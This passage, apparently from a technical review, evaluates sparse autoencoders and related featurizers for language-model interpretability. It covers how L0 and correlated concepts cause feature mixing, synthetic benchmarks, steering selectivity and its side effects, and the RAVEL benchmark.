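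On Gemma-2-2B, they reduced the weight by a constant factor from each group to the next inward. With a factor of about 0.75, the resulting SAE did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary matryoshka SAE on probing with few features, feature splitting (how far a general concept breaks into specific features), and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). TPP tests whether deleting the features for one class damages the probe for that class more than the probes for others.

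The TPP result is now weak evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the metric on synthetic data and found that TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well SAEs recovered the true directions.

### Too few active features

An SAE with a feature for every concept can still hedge if only a few features can be active at a time. The average number of active features is called L0. *Sparse but Wrong* examines the case where L0 is lower than the average number of concepts present. It mostly uses BatchTopK SAEs, which allow precise control of L0 because they keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs.

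In its smallest experiment, each of five concepts was present 40% of the time, so the true L0 (the average number of concepts present at once) was 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE mixed correlated concepts during training, even though it started from the correct solution.

A larger experiment had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct SAE would look much worse on such a plot. The paper also proves that, when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

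Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many features remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every feature. The damage from a low L0 was also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong features at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right features.

To find the right L0 without knowing the concepts, *Sparse but Wrong* averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Directions overlap when they mix in the same correlated concept, so a low average suggests little mixing. In the larger experiment, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes based on a few SAE features also performed best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

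The similarity measure is less reliable on real models than these results might suggest. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve had a long flat stretch, so it could rule out very low values but not identify an exact optimum. The main experiments with known concepts also used concept directions at right angles to each other. If a network instead represents "December" and "Christmas" by overlapping directions, as in the word-compression models described earlier, faithful features would overlap too, and minimising the overlap could favour the wrong SAE.

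In *Feature Hedging*, L0 had only a minor effect on the hedging degree compared with width. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later results. The hedging degree measures what happens when an SAE gets more features, but a BatchTopK SAE keeps the same limit on how many can be active. If that limit causes the mixing, adding features may not remove it, and the hedging degree would be too low.

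### Synthetic benchmarks with known factors

These experiments involve few concepts, and each research group has tended to build its own tests. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger, standard test. It generates activations with 768 entries from 16,384 factors, each with its own direction. About 34 factors are active at a time. Of the 16,384 factors, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be active together. The benchmark also adds random correlations between factors. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than there are concepts.

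The benchmark's version of MCC compares the direction of each SAE feature with the true direction of its matched factor. It doesn't compare their values, so correlation between the factors can't inflate the score of a fixed set of features the way it does with the usual MCC. The comparison is possible only because the true directions are known. A separate F1 score combines each feature's precision and recall in detecting its best-matching factor.

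Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 among the SAEs, about 0.88. Supervised linear probes averaged 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to detect the factors much more accurately. Every factor is a linear direction, so nonlinear concepts can't explain the gap.

Reconstruction quality poorly predicted how well an SAE recovered the factors. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the factors best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit what the earlier features left unexplained, had the best reconstruction but recovered the factors poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which made the factors' directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but their MCC and F1 fell.

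Precision was also misleading on its own. As L0 rose, recall increased and precision fell. Choosing an SAE by precision would therefore favour a low L0, which caused every feature to mix concepts in *Sparse but Wrong*.

Making the random correlations stronger improved reconstruction for every type of SAE except matryoshka, and slightly lowered F1. The effect on MCC was mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that overlap between directions and the hierarchy of factors matter more than correlation. But the correlations in this test are weak. By their formula, the typical size is about 0.05 in the standard version. It reaches only roughly 0.08 in the strongest version, because a rescaling step that keeps the correlations mathematically valid also limits their size. The small effect is therefore little evidence about concepts with a correlation of 0.8.

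Chanin used the same synthetic data to test the scores themselves on 35 SAEs of five types. Probes that could use 16 SAE features to detect a single factor had an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe with 16 features can combine them to cancel some of the mixing, much as a regression does in R², so its accuracy shows that the information is present but not that any single feature isolates it.

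Even spurious correlation removal (SCR), a test aimed directly at correlated concepts, did poorly. SCR trains a probe on examples in which two concepts always occur together, deletes the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Chanin included an artificial SAE whose features matched 4,096 of the factors exactly, but at the standard setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

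## A controlled test of detection with correlated concepts

Mueller and colleagues generate text so that they know which concepts each sentence contains and can adjust the correlation between them, then take the activations from real language models. Synthetic benchmarks generate activations directly, so they can't show how featurizers handle correlated concepts in a real model.

### Sentences with four known concepts

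A grammar builds each sentence by choosing at random among permitted phrases. Every sentence has a label for each of four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain (subject matter) | news, science, fantasy, other |

The labels determine which phrases the grammar may use. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labeled active, past, negative and fantasy. The labels have 48 combinations of values, which are about equally common when no correlations are added. The training set has more than 382,000 sentences, and the test set has 1,007, or about 21 per combination.

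Mueller and colleagues select training sentences so that the correlation between science and positive sentiment is as close as possible to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. At 1, a sentence is positive exactly when it is scientific. They train only the featurizer on these sentences and leave the language model unchanged. The concepts in the test set are always uncorrelated.

The selection also changes how common the concepts are. In the full set, a third of the sentences are positive and a quarter are scientific. With those frequencies, the correlation can't exceed 0.82, even if every scientific sentence is positive. To reach 0.9 or 1, the selection must bring the two labels closer in frequency, so results at these levels may partly reflect that change.

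### The featurizers

The two language models are Pythia-70M, which is very small, and Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues chose them because other researchers had already released SAEs for both, which provide a comparison.

The supervised method trains a linear probe for each value, such as "science". The science probe's training data contain equal numbers of scientific and non-scientific sentences, but this does not remove the correlation between science and sentiment.

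Three of the unsupervised methods are SAEs that differ in which activations can switch a feature on. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design works best for a particular arrangement of concepts. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. In a Top-K SAE, only the k features with the largest values are active, which suits concepts that lie in different directions and need the same number of features.

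Hindupur and colleagues designed a third type, SpADE, to relax these assumptions. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ, and the SAE computes

f = sparsemax(−λ‖h − w₁‖², −λ‖h − w₂‖², …),

where sparsemax turns a list of scores into non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and can set many of them to exactly zero. A feature is therefore active when h is close to its prototype compared with the other prototypes. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. No flat boundary or angle isolates the middle one, but a SpADE feature with its prototype at 2 can.

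The remaining method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from differences between pairs of inputs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". These descriptions differ in three concepts but share a shape and an object. If concepts correspond to directions, subtracting one activation from the other cancels what the texts share. The autoencoder rebuilds the difference from as few features as possible and doesn't need labels for which concepts changed.

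Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that this method recovers the changing concepts up to reordering and rescaling. The concepts may be statistically dependent, but for any two concepts, some data pairs must differ in one and not the other. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

Mueller and colleagues randomly pair each training sentence with another. In the uncorrelated data, these pairs differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average. They follow the theory in training shift autoencoders on the model's final layer, but train the other featurizers on the middle layer. They acknowledge that using different layers makes the comparison less clean, although the other SAEs tended to do worse on the final layer in pilot experiments.

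### Matching scores as the correlation rises

For each value, Mueller and colleagues find the feature that correlates with it most strongly in the training data, then measure that feature's correlation with the value on the test set. MCC averages these correlations, first over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts.

Up to a correlation of 0.9, probes had a substantially higher MCC than the other methods. The scores of probes and SpADE were fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5, while those of shift autoencoders held steady until the correlation was complete. Shift autoencoders did best among the unsupervised methods. Top-K SAEs also did well overall, but less well on positive sentiment. The SAEs trained on the grammar's sentences scored about as well as the public ones, which were trained on much larger collections of natural text. Shift autoencoders beat the public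 SAEs on Pythia but not on Gemma.

The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice. Probes again did best, but their scores dropped sharply at a correlation of 0.9. Top-K SAEs and shift autoencoders were still among the best unsupervised methods trained on the grammar, though the public SAEs recovered past tense much better, especially on Gemma. This second test is a useful check because each concept has two equally common values, so the correlation can be set to any level without changing how often each value occurs. The concepts are also harder to separate by vocabulary, since a word like "explained" can indicate either one.

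This procedure avoids both problems that inflated MCC in the constructed examples. The test concepts are uncorrelated, so correlated factors can't raise the score. Having many features is also unlikely to raise it, because a feature that matches a concept by chance in the training data will probably not match it again in the test data.

MCC can drop even if the featurizer hasn't mixed the concepts, because the procedure may select the wrong feature. At a training correlation of 0.9, a feature that detects only science also correlates with positive sentiment at 0.9. The procedure would select this feature over a noisy sentiment feature with a correlation of 0.85, and the science feature would score about zero for sentiment on the test set. The public SAEs can be used to check for this, because their features don't depend on the grammar. Any drop in their scores as the correlation rises must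 come from selecting the wrong features.

A steady MCC doesn't rule out mixing either. On uncorrelated test data, a feature that weights science a fifth as much as sentiment loses only 2% of its correlation with sentiment.

### Why moderate correlation did little damage

The earlier formula for a probe's weights helps explain why the scores stayed steady for so long. It predicts that a probe relies on a correlate mainly when its measurement of the target is noisy. Noise was low in this experiment, since probes classified every concept almost perfectly. The table shows the formula's predicted correlation between a sentiment probe's output and sentiment on uncorrelated test data, for low noise (s = 0.05) and high noise (s = 1).

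| Correlation in training | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

When noise is low, correlation lowers the score only slightly until it is nearly complete, but when noise is high, a correlation of 0.9 already lowers the score by a fifth. The formula assumes a simpler probe than the experiment used, but it suggests that the experiment's steady results may not apply to concepts that a model represents weakly.

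The training data also contain many exceptions to the correlation, although in theory a few would be enough. For tense and voice, a correlation of 0.9 means that 5% of sentences break the pattern, which could be about 10,000 sentences if the selection keeps every sentence that fits. A smaller natural dataset might have only a few.

Mueller and colleagues say that the theory behind shift autoencoders predicts the autoencoders' steady scores. The theory requires that concepts sometimes change separately, which they do at any correlation below 1. But the proof also requires changes that vary continuously, and the labels are discrete.

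Let s and t be balanced yes-or-no concepts with correlation r. Their changes between two texts, Δs and Δt, can each be −1, 0 or 1. Only one of the mixed features (Δs + Δt)/2 and (Δs − Δt)/2 is active when both concepts change, but both are active when only one concept changes. A random pair of texts changes both concepts with probability (1 + r²)/4 and exactly one with probability (1 − r²)/2, so above r = 0.58 the mixed features are sparser on average than the correct ones. With continuous changes the mixed features can't be sparser, because Δs and Δt almost never have exactly the same size. The grammar's varied vocabulary may make concepts stronger in some sentences than in others, which would bring the experiment closer to the theory.

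Reconstruction also indicates how the correlation affected the SAEs. The table shows, for the test set, how many feature values were zero and how much of the variance in Gemma's activations each SAE reconstructed.

| SAE | Zeros, Pythia | Zeros, Gemma | Variance, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 54–59% | 50% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Top-K | 97.6% | 99.4% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
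| SpADE | 59–67% | 96–97% | 90.6% | 89.5% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

On Gemma, the Top-K and SpADE SAEs got worse at reconstructing uncorrelated sentences once the training correlation reached 0.9, which suggests that they had adapted to the correlation. The ReLU SAE did not get worse, but it was hardly sparse, with half of its features active at any time. These differences in sparsity also make it hard to attribute differences in MCC to the shape of each SAE's features.

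Mueller and colleagues changed their emphasis between versions of the paper. In the first version, they warned that correlations above 0.5 degrade most methods, including supervised ones, and advised researchers to investigate the correlates of any concept they study. In the later version, they call correlation a small concern for the best architectures unless it is nearly complete. They also removed the mention of increasing correlations from the abstract in the version published at ACL 2026.

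The two statements are compatible because one is about most methods and the other is about the best ones. The figure of 0.5 is somewhat imprecise, since the experiments tested nothing between 0.5 and 0.9. The original advice is safer for natural text, where concepts may be noisier and exceptions rarer. An evaluator who doesn't know all the correlates also can't check whether any correlation is nearly complete.

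### Many features for each concept

Even without correlation, the SAEs' MCC scores were far below 1. To find out why, Mueller and colleagues calculated DCI scores and a related score called explicitness, which is high when a simple probe predicts the concepts as well as a complex one. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. They conclude that most features respond to a single concept, but that each concept is spread over many features.

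In feature splitting, one feature might respond to scientists, another to experiments and another to theories, with no single feature for science. Splitting lowers MCC even if none of the features responds to anything unrelated to science. Suppose a quarter of sentences are scientific and ten features each detect a different tenth of those. Each feature then has a correlation of only 0.28 with the science label, although together the features identify the scientific sentences perfectly.

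To measure the splitting, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only k features. They first trained a probe on all the features with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, then trained a new probe on the k features with the largest weights. For most SAEs, performance began to level off at about ten features, where it was close to that of a probe on the full activation vector. For ReLU SAEs, performance was still improving at 50 features, which is unsurprising because so many of their features were active.

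The need for ten features could mean that a concept like "science" has several dimensions in the model, as Mueller and colleagues suggest. It could also come from the grammar. Most of the rules that produce words offer more than ten options, so an SAE could learn separate features for individual words or phrases. In either case, someone who examines only the best-matching feature would miss much of the concept.

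The high disentanglement score is weaker evidence than it looks because the SAEs are very wide. The Top-K SAEs keep 128 features active, so the percentages of zeros imply about 5,300 features on Pythia and 21,000 on Gemma, or more than a thousand for each of the four concepts. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, ten features per factor were enough to raise the disentanglement score of a fully mixed encoder to about 0.80. Mueller and colleagues use a randomly initialised SAE as a baseline for MCC. The disentanglement score of that SAE would show how much of the high score comes from width alone.

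Width affects completeness in the same direction. If ten of 5,300 features contribute equally to predicting a concept, completeness is 1 − log 10 / log 5,300 = 0.73, which is fairly high. A low score therefore implies that the probe spreads importance over many more than ten features, even though ten are enough to predict the concept nearly as well. High informativeness and explicitness are weak evidence about the SAEs themselves, since linear probes could already predict the concepts almost perfectly from the original activations.

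Mueller and colleagues point out that steering can test what these scores imply. If most features represent a single concept, steering one feature should change that concept and no others.

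## Steering one feature and measuring every concept

Mueller and colleagues ran the steering test on the same four-concept sentences, and steering one feature usually changed several concepts.

### The steering procedure

The four concepts have 11 values between them. For each value, the test has these steps:

1. Find the feature that correlates most strongly with the value, say "science".
2. Encode the middle-layer activation h of a sentence, set that feature to five times its largest value in the training data, and decode.
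3. Add back the reconstruction error and run the rest of the language model.
4. Apply linear probes to the final layer and record how the log-odds of all 11 values change.

The log-odds of a value are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the probe assigns to that value. Increasing the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The intervention is simpler than this list suggests. Let m be the feature's largest training value and v its decoder direction. Raising the feature from f to 5m changes the decoded vector by (5m − f)v, and adding the reconstruction error gives

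ĥ + (5m − f)v + (h − ĥ) = h + (5m − f)v.

Steering adds one long vector to the original activation. The encoder affects only which feature the researchers select and how strongly they steer it.

### Selectivity and concept independence

Let Δ(i→j) be the change in the log-odds of value j when someone steers the feature for value i. Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

selectivity of feature i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(i→j)|

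independence of concept i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(j→i)|

Both sums leave out other values of the same concept. Selectivity measures how much a feature disturbs other concepts, and independence measures how much other features disturb a concept. A made-up example with two features shows the difference:

| Steered feature | Change in "positive" | Change in "science" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment feature | 4 | 2 |
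| Science feature | 1 | 3 |

The selectivity of the sentiment feature is 4/2 = 2, and that of the science feature is 3/1 = 3. The independence of "positive" is 4/1 = 4, and that of "science" is 3/2 = 1.5. The science feature is more selective, but "science" is the less independent concept because the sentiment feature strongly affects it.

All four scores exceed 1, which is possible because the scores have no upper limit. A selectivity of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the off-target effects combined, and a feature with no off-target effects would have infinite selectivity.

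A feature in the experiment has eight off-target values on average (seven for a domain, eight for a sentiment, nine for a tense or voice). A selectivity of 0.29 means the off-target effects add up to 1/0.29 ≈ 3.4 times the intended effect. With eight off-target values, each effect averages 43% of the intended one.

The selectivity score depends heavily on how many concepts the evaluator measures. If every off-target effect is 10% of the intended one, selectivity is 1.25 with eight off-target values and 0.15 with 66. Adding a concept can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from different lists of concepts are not comparable. Averaging the off-target effects would remove this problem, but an evaluator could then improve the score by adding concepts that no feature affects.

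Two details of the scoring may make features look less selective than they are. First, any shift in a two-valued concept, such as tense, counts twice in the sum, because the log-odds of "past" rise by exactly as much as those of "present" fall. Second, the formulas in the first version of the paper use log p, although its heatmaps show log-odds. If Mueller and colleagues computed the scores with log p, a value that starts at a probability of 0.25 could gain at most log 4 ≈ 1.4, whereas an off-target value could fall without limit.

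### How selective the features were

The later version of the paper gives these mean selectivity scores. The last column converts each one to an average off-target effect, assuming eight off-target values.

| Model and SAE | Correlation in training | Mean selectivity | Average off-target effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 43% |
| Pythia-70M, Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 15% |
| Pythia-70M, Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 24% |
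| Gemma-2-2B, Top-K | 0.1 | 0.45 | 28% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Top-K | 0.9 | 0.67 | 19% |

On Pythia, the Top-K SAE was much more selective than the ReLU SAE. Raising the correlation between science and positive sentiment made the Top-K features less selective on Pythia but more selective on Gemma, so there is no consistent sign that correlated training data caused the off-target effects.

However, the averages are poorly suited to finding such an effect. Only two of the 11 features' 88 off-target effects link science with positive sentiment, and those two could grow a lot without changing the mean much. Averaging over many uncorrelated pairs hid the entanglement in the image experiments of Träuble and colleagues in the same way.

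### Selecting features by their effect

A feature that correlates with a label may not be the best one to steer, so Mueller and colleagues also select features by gradient attribution. They compute the gradient of a final-layer probe's log-odds for a concept with respect to each feature, then multiply it by the feature's current value. The result approximates the effect of setting the feature to zero. They then steer the feature with the largest average attribution.

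This was the main method in the first version of the paper, which reported the mean scores below. The score for the best single feature or concept is in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.23 (0.62) |
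| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.21 (0.51) |

The later version moves gradient selection to an appendix, where Mueller and colleagues say that it produces much larger changes in log-odds and slightly lower selectivity. The drop in selectivity is slight for the ReLU SAE, but the Top-K SAE on Pythia scored 0.27 with gradient selection and 0.84 with correlation. Other details may have changed between the versions, but the gap suggests that the advantage of Top-K SAEs depends on how researchers choose features.

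Neither method tests whether a feature is selective. Correlation doesn't account for a feature's effect on the output, and gradient attribution favours features with a large effect on the target concept, regardless of their effect on other concepts. The best scores show that some fairly selective features exist. At a score of 2.74, for example, the average off-target effect is about 5% of the intended one. A search that also penalised off-target effects might find more such features.

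### Why additive effects do not imply selective ones

Mueller and colleagues also tested disjointness, or whether the effects of two features add up:

Δ(i and j together → i) = Δ(i→i) + Δ(j→i).

They steered the feature for a concept together with an unrelated feature and compared the actual change with this prediction. R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in the later version. In the first version it was at least 0.93, even at a training correlation of 0.9.

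In the two-feature example, the features would pass if steering both raised each concept by 5, side effects included.

A high R² shows that the features don't interact. Mueller and colleagues also conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions in the activation space, but that doesn't follow. Suppose we replace the science feature with an exact copy of the sentiment feature, so that each feature raises "positive" by 4 and "science" by 2. If the network responds in proportion to the size of the push, steering both features raises the two concepts by 8 and 4, exactly as additivity predicts. The features pass the test even though they overlap completely.

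The design of the network also makes additivity likely. In both language models, each layer adds its output to the activation vector it receives, so the vector that steering adds in the middle layer is still present in the final layer. The added vector also changes the outputs of later layers, but these layers first rescale their input to a standard size, which limits how much their outputs can change. When the added vector is large enough, it therefore accounts for most of the change at the final layer. A linear probe's response to two added vectors is the sum of its responses to each, whatever the features represent.

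For sparse shift autoencoders, additivity may follow from algebra alone. Mueller and colleagues train these autoencoders on the final layer, which is also the layer they probe. If they also steer there, no part of the network lies between the intervention and the probe, and the R² of 1.00 they report in every condition is guaranteed.

R² is also insensitive to errors in small effects. Suppose steering two features together changes the log-odds by 20 in two cases and by 1 in eight cases, while additivity predicts 20 and 0.5. The prediction is half the true effect in eight of the ten cases, but R² is 0.997. In the actual test, every case includes the feature for the measured concept, so large intended effects probably dominate R². The first version also mentions varying the steering strength in this test, which would spread out the results and make a high R² easier to achieve.

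Additivity is still useful for canceling side effects. In the example, steering the sentiment feature at full strength and the science feature at −⅔ changes "science" by 2 − 2 = 0 and "positive" by 4 − ⅔ ≈ 3.3. Canceling side effects on more concepts would require more features, with effects that differ enough to cancel each other.

### Do off-target effects show that features are entangled?

The steering results show that pushing hard along these decoder directions changes the outputs of several probes. It is less certain whether the features themselves are entangled, because the size of the push, the probes and the choice of features could each contribute to this result.

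Five times the largest training value is a stronger activation than any ordinary sentence produces. If every effect grew in proportion to steering strength, selectivity would be the same at any strength, because the numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor. But if the intended effect levels off while the side effects keep growing, strong steering will make a feature look less selective than mild steering. The disjointness test can't show whether this is happening, since two effects can add up perfectly even if each one levels off.

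Mueller and colleagues argue that the probes do not cause the off-target effect, because each final-layer probe is accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. That is good evidence about ordinary sentences, but steering can push activations far outside the range those sentences produce. Suppose a tense probe gives a weight of 0.1 to a direction unrelated to tense, and activations vary by only ±0.5 along that direction in ordinary sentences. This variation changes the log-odds by at most 0.05, which hardly affects accuracy, but steering by 50 along the same direction would change them by 5. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the off-target effect arises this way.

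A change in a probe's reading also doesn't guarantee a change in the text the model generates. The probe reads the final layer along the direction that best separates the training labels, and the model may not use that direction to predict the next word.

### Features that detect and features that control

The choice of feature matters because detecting a concept and producing it seem to be largely separate roles. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles for 100 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They first used the logit lens, which converts a feature's decoder direction straight into token predictions, to list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. For one feature, the list consists of variants of "hair".

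The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on its list. For the output score, they steer the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked token on the list. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

with and without steering. The output score is the difference.

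Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the reverse was true. In one early layer, a feature with an input score of 0.82 activated on "primary" but had almost no effect when steered moderately. When it was steered strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". The "hair" feature, in a late layer, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, and steering it more strongly produced only the word "hair".

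Mueller and colleagues steer in the middle layers, where features scored low on both measures. Those layers may contain neither strong detectors nor strong controllers, at least by these definitions.

Because the definitions are narrow, a low input score does not show that a feature is a poor detector. A feature that reliably detects a concept but promotes other words also gets a low score. The "hair" feature, for instance, might activate on words that tend to come before "hair". The output score measures whether steering promotes the tokens on a feature's own list, and Arad and colleagues judge steering in their main experiment by counting the same tokens in the generated text, so some agreement between the two is unsurprising.

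Arad and colleagues' results on AxBench, a public steering benchmark, are more independent because another language model grades the text. They report that removing features with low output scores improved SAE steering two- to threefold, but the baseline for this comparison is the scores AxBench had published. Their own run without filtering already scored higher than those. Compared with that run, the best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (21%).

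Later work supports the distinction between detection and control. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks and steering methods, picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best approach. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations but not aligned with its output, so steering them has no effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering with a direction that separates two behaviours very well may induce the opposite of the intended one.

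This distinction explains why a high detection score is a poor guide to steering, but it does not fully explain the low selectivity. If the only problem were that the selected features had weak control over their own concepts, gradient selection should have raised selectivity, because it finds features with strong effects. The intended effects did become much larger, but the off-target effects grew at least as fast.

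### Side effects in generated text

Mueller and colleagues give a few examples of steered text as a sanity check. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time," with a story about buying a box of pencils. When they steered the science feature of a Top-K SAE trained on uncorrelated concepts, the story was about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on completely correlated concepts, the story was about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition, making it both medical and more positive. They say steering with SAEs trained on completely correlated data tended to change several concepts at once, but a few examples can't show how often this happens.

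Studies of generated text in other models have also found side effects. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) steered a "dog" feature from a public SAE and found that the text could include unrelated concepts or become incoherent, depending on the steering strength. The same feature also activated on unrelated text, so these side effects seem to come partly from what the feature represents.

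Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They added or removed directions in the activations without using SAEs, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves on its target, so raising a score from 0.80 to 0.84 counts as 0.20. Side effects enter a separate score:

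entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²),

where the average covers all datasets outside the target. Unlike selectivity, this does not automatically get worse as the list of datasets grows.

Some side effects had no obvious connection to the target. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting the text they were given, Gemma-2-2B agreed more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones. Steering Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce one kind of demographic bias could worsen another. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, were among the most affected, while scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2%. An evaluator who checked only reasoning would have found almost no side effects.

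Siu and colleagues also show that steering strength matters. By default, they rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The fixed multiple of five that Mueller and colleagues use may therefore produce larger side effects than careful practical steering would.

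The broadest measurements come from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the mean activation on prompts that suppress it from the mean activation on prompts that express it. They found the range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the effect of one behaviour's direction on another behaviour as the average slope of the second behaviour's score against steering strength.

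Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects do not come from disturbing the network in general. The number of significant pairs depends partly on the sample size, so a larger study would find more small effects.

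Around 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse. This pattern was much weaker in unsteered answers, where the largest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation in scores. Correlations between behaviours in ordinary text would therefore have been a poor guide to the side effects of steering. Steering may have this effect because the prompts used to construct the directions differed in how elaborate an answer they called for, as well as in the intended behaviour. Many directions would then contain some elaboration, much as a sentiment probe picks up science. Some of the links may also follow from what the behaviours mean, since a concise answer can hardly give a long explanation.

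Side effects often ran in only one direction or had opposite signs depending on which concept was steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. The angle between two steering directions is the same whichever one researchers steer, so it cannot fully predict these effects. Ong and colleagues found that such similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

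These results depend on the language model that scored the answers. A second model's scores agreed closely with the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. Two language models may make the same errors, so the figures are better evidence that side effects are common than of the size of any particular one.

Some side effects may be predictable before steering. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to estimate how steering at one layer would affect a later one, then applied probes for the other behaviours at that later layer. Among the largest predicted effects, they got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) attempts similar predictions for individual SAE features.

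## What current interpretability benchmarks test about other concepts

RAVEL, SAEBench, AxBench and MIB are public benchmarks that researchers can use to compare featurizers for language models. They differ in whether a feature loses points for affecting a concept other than its own, and in which other concepts count.

### RAVEL: swapping one attribute of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a feature can carry one attribute of an entity without the others. For example, to complete "Paris is in the country of", a language model has to retrieve one of several facts it has stored about Paris. The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

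The test uses an interchange intervention, which replaces a feature's value in one text with its value in another. For a country feature, it has these steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of", but insert the recorded value at "Paris".
3. Check whether the model now answers "Japan".
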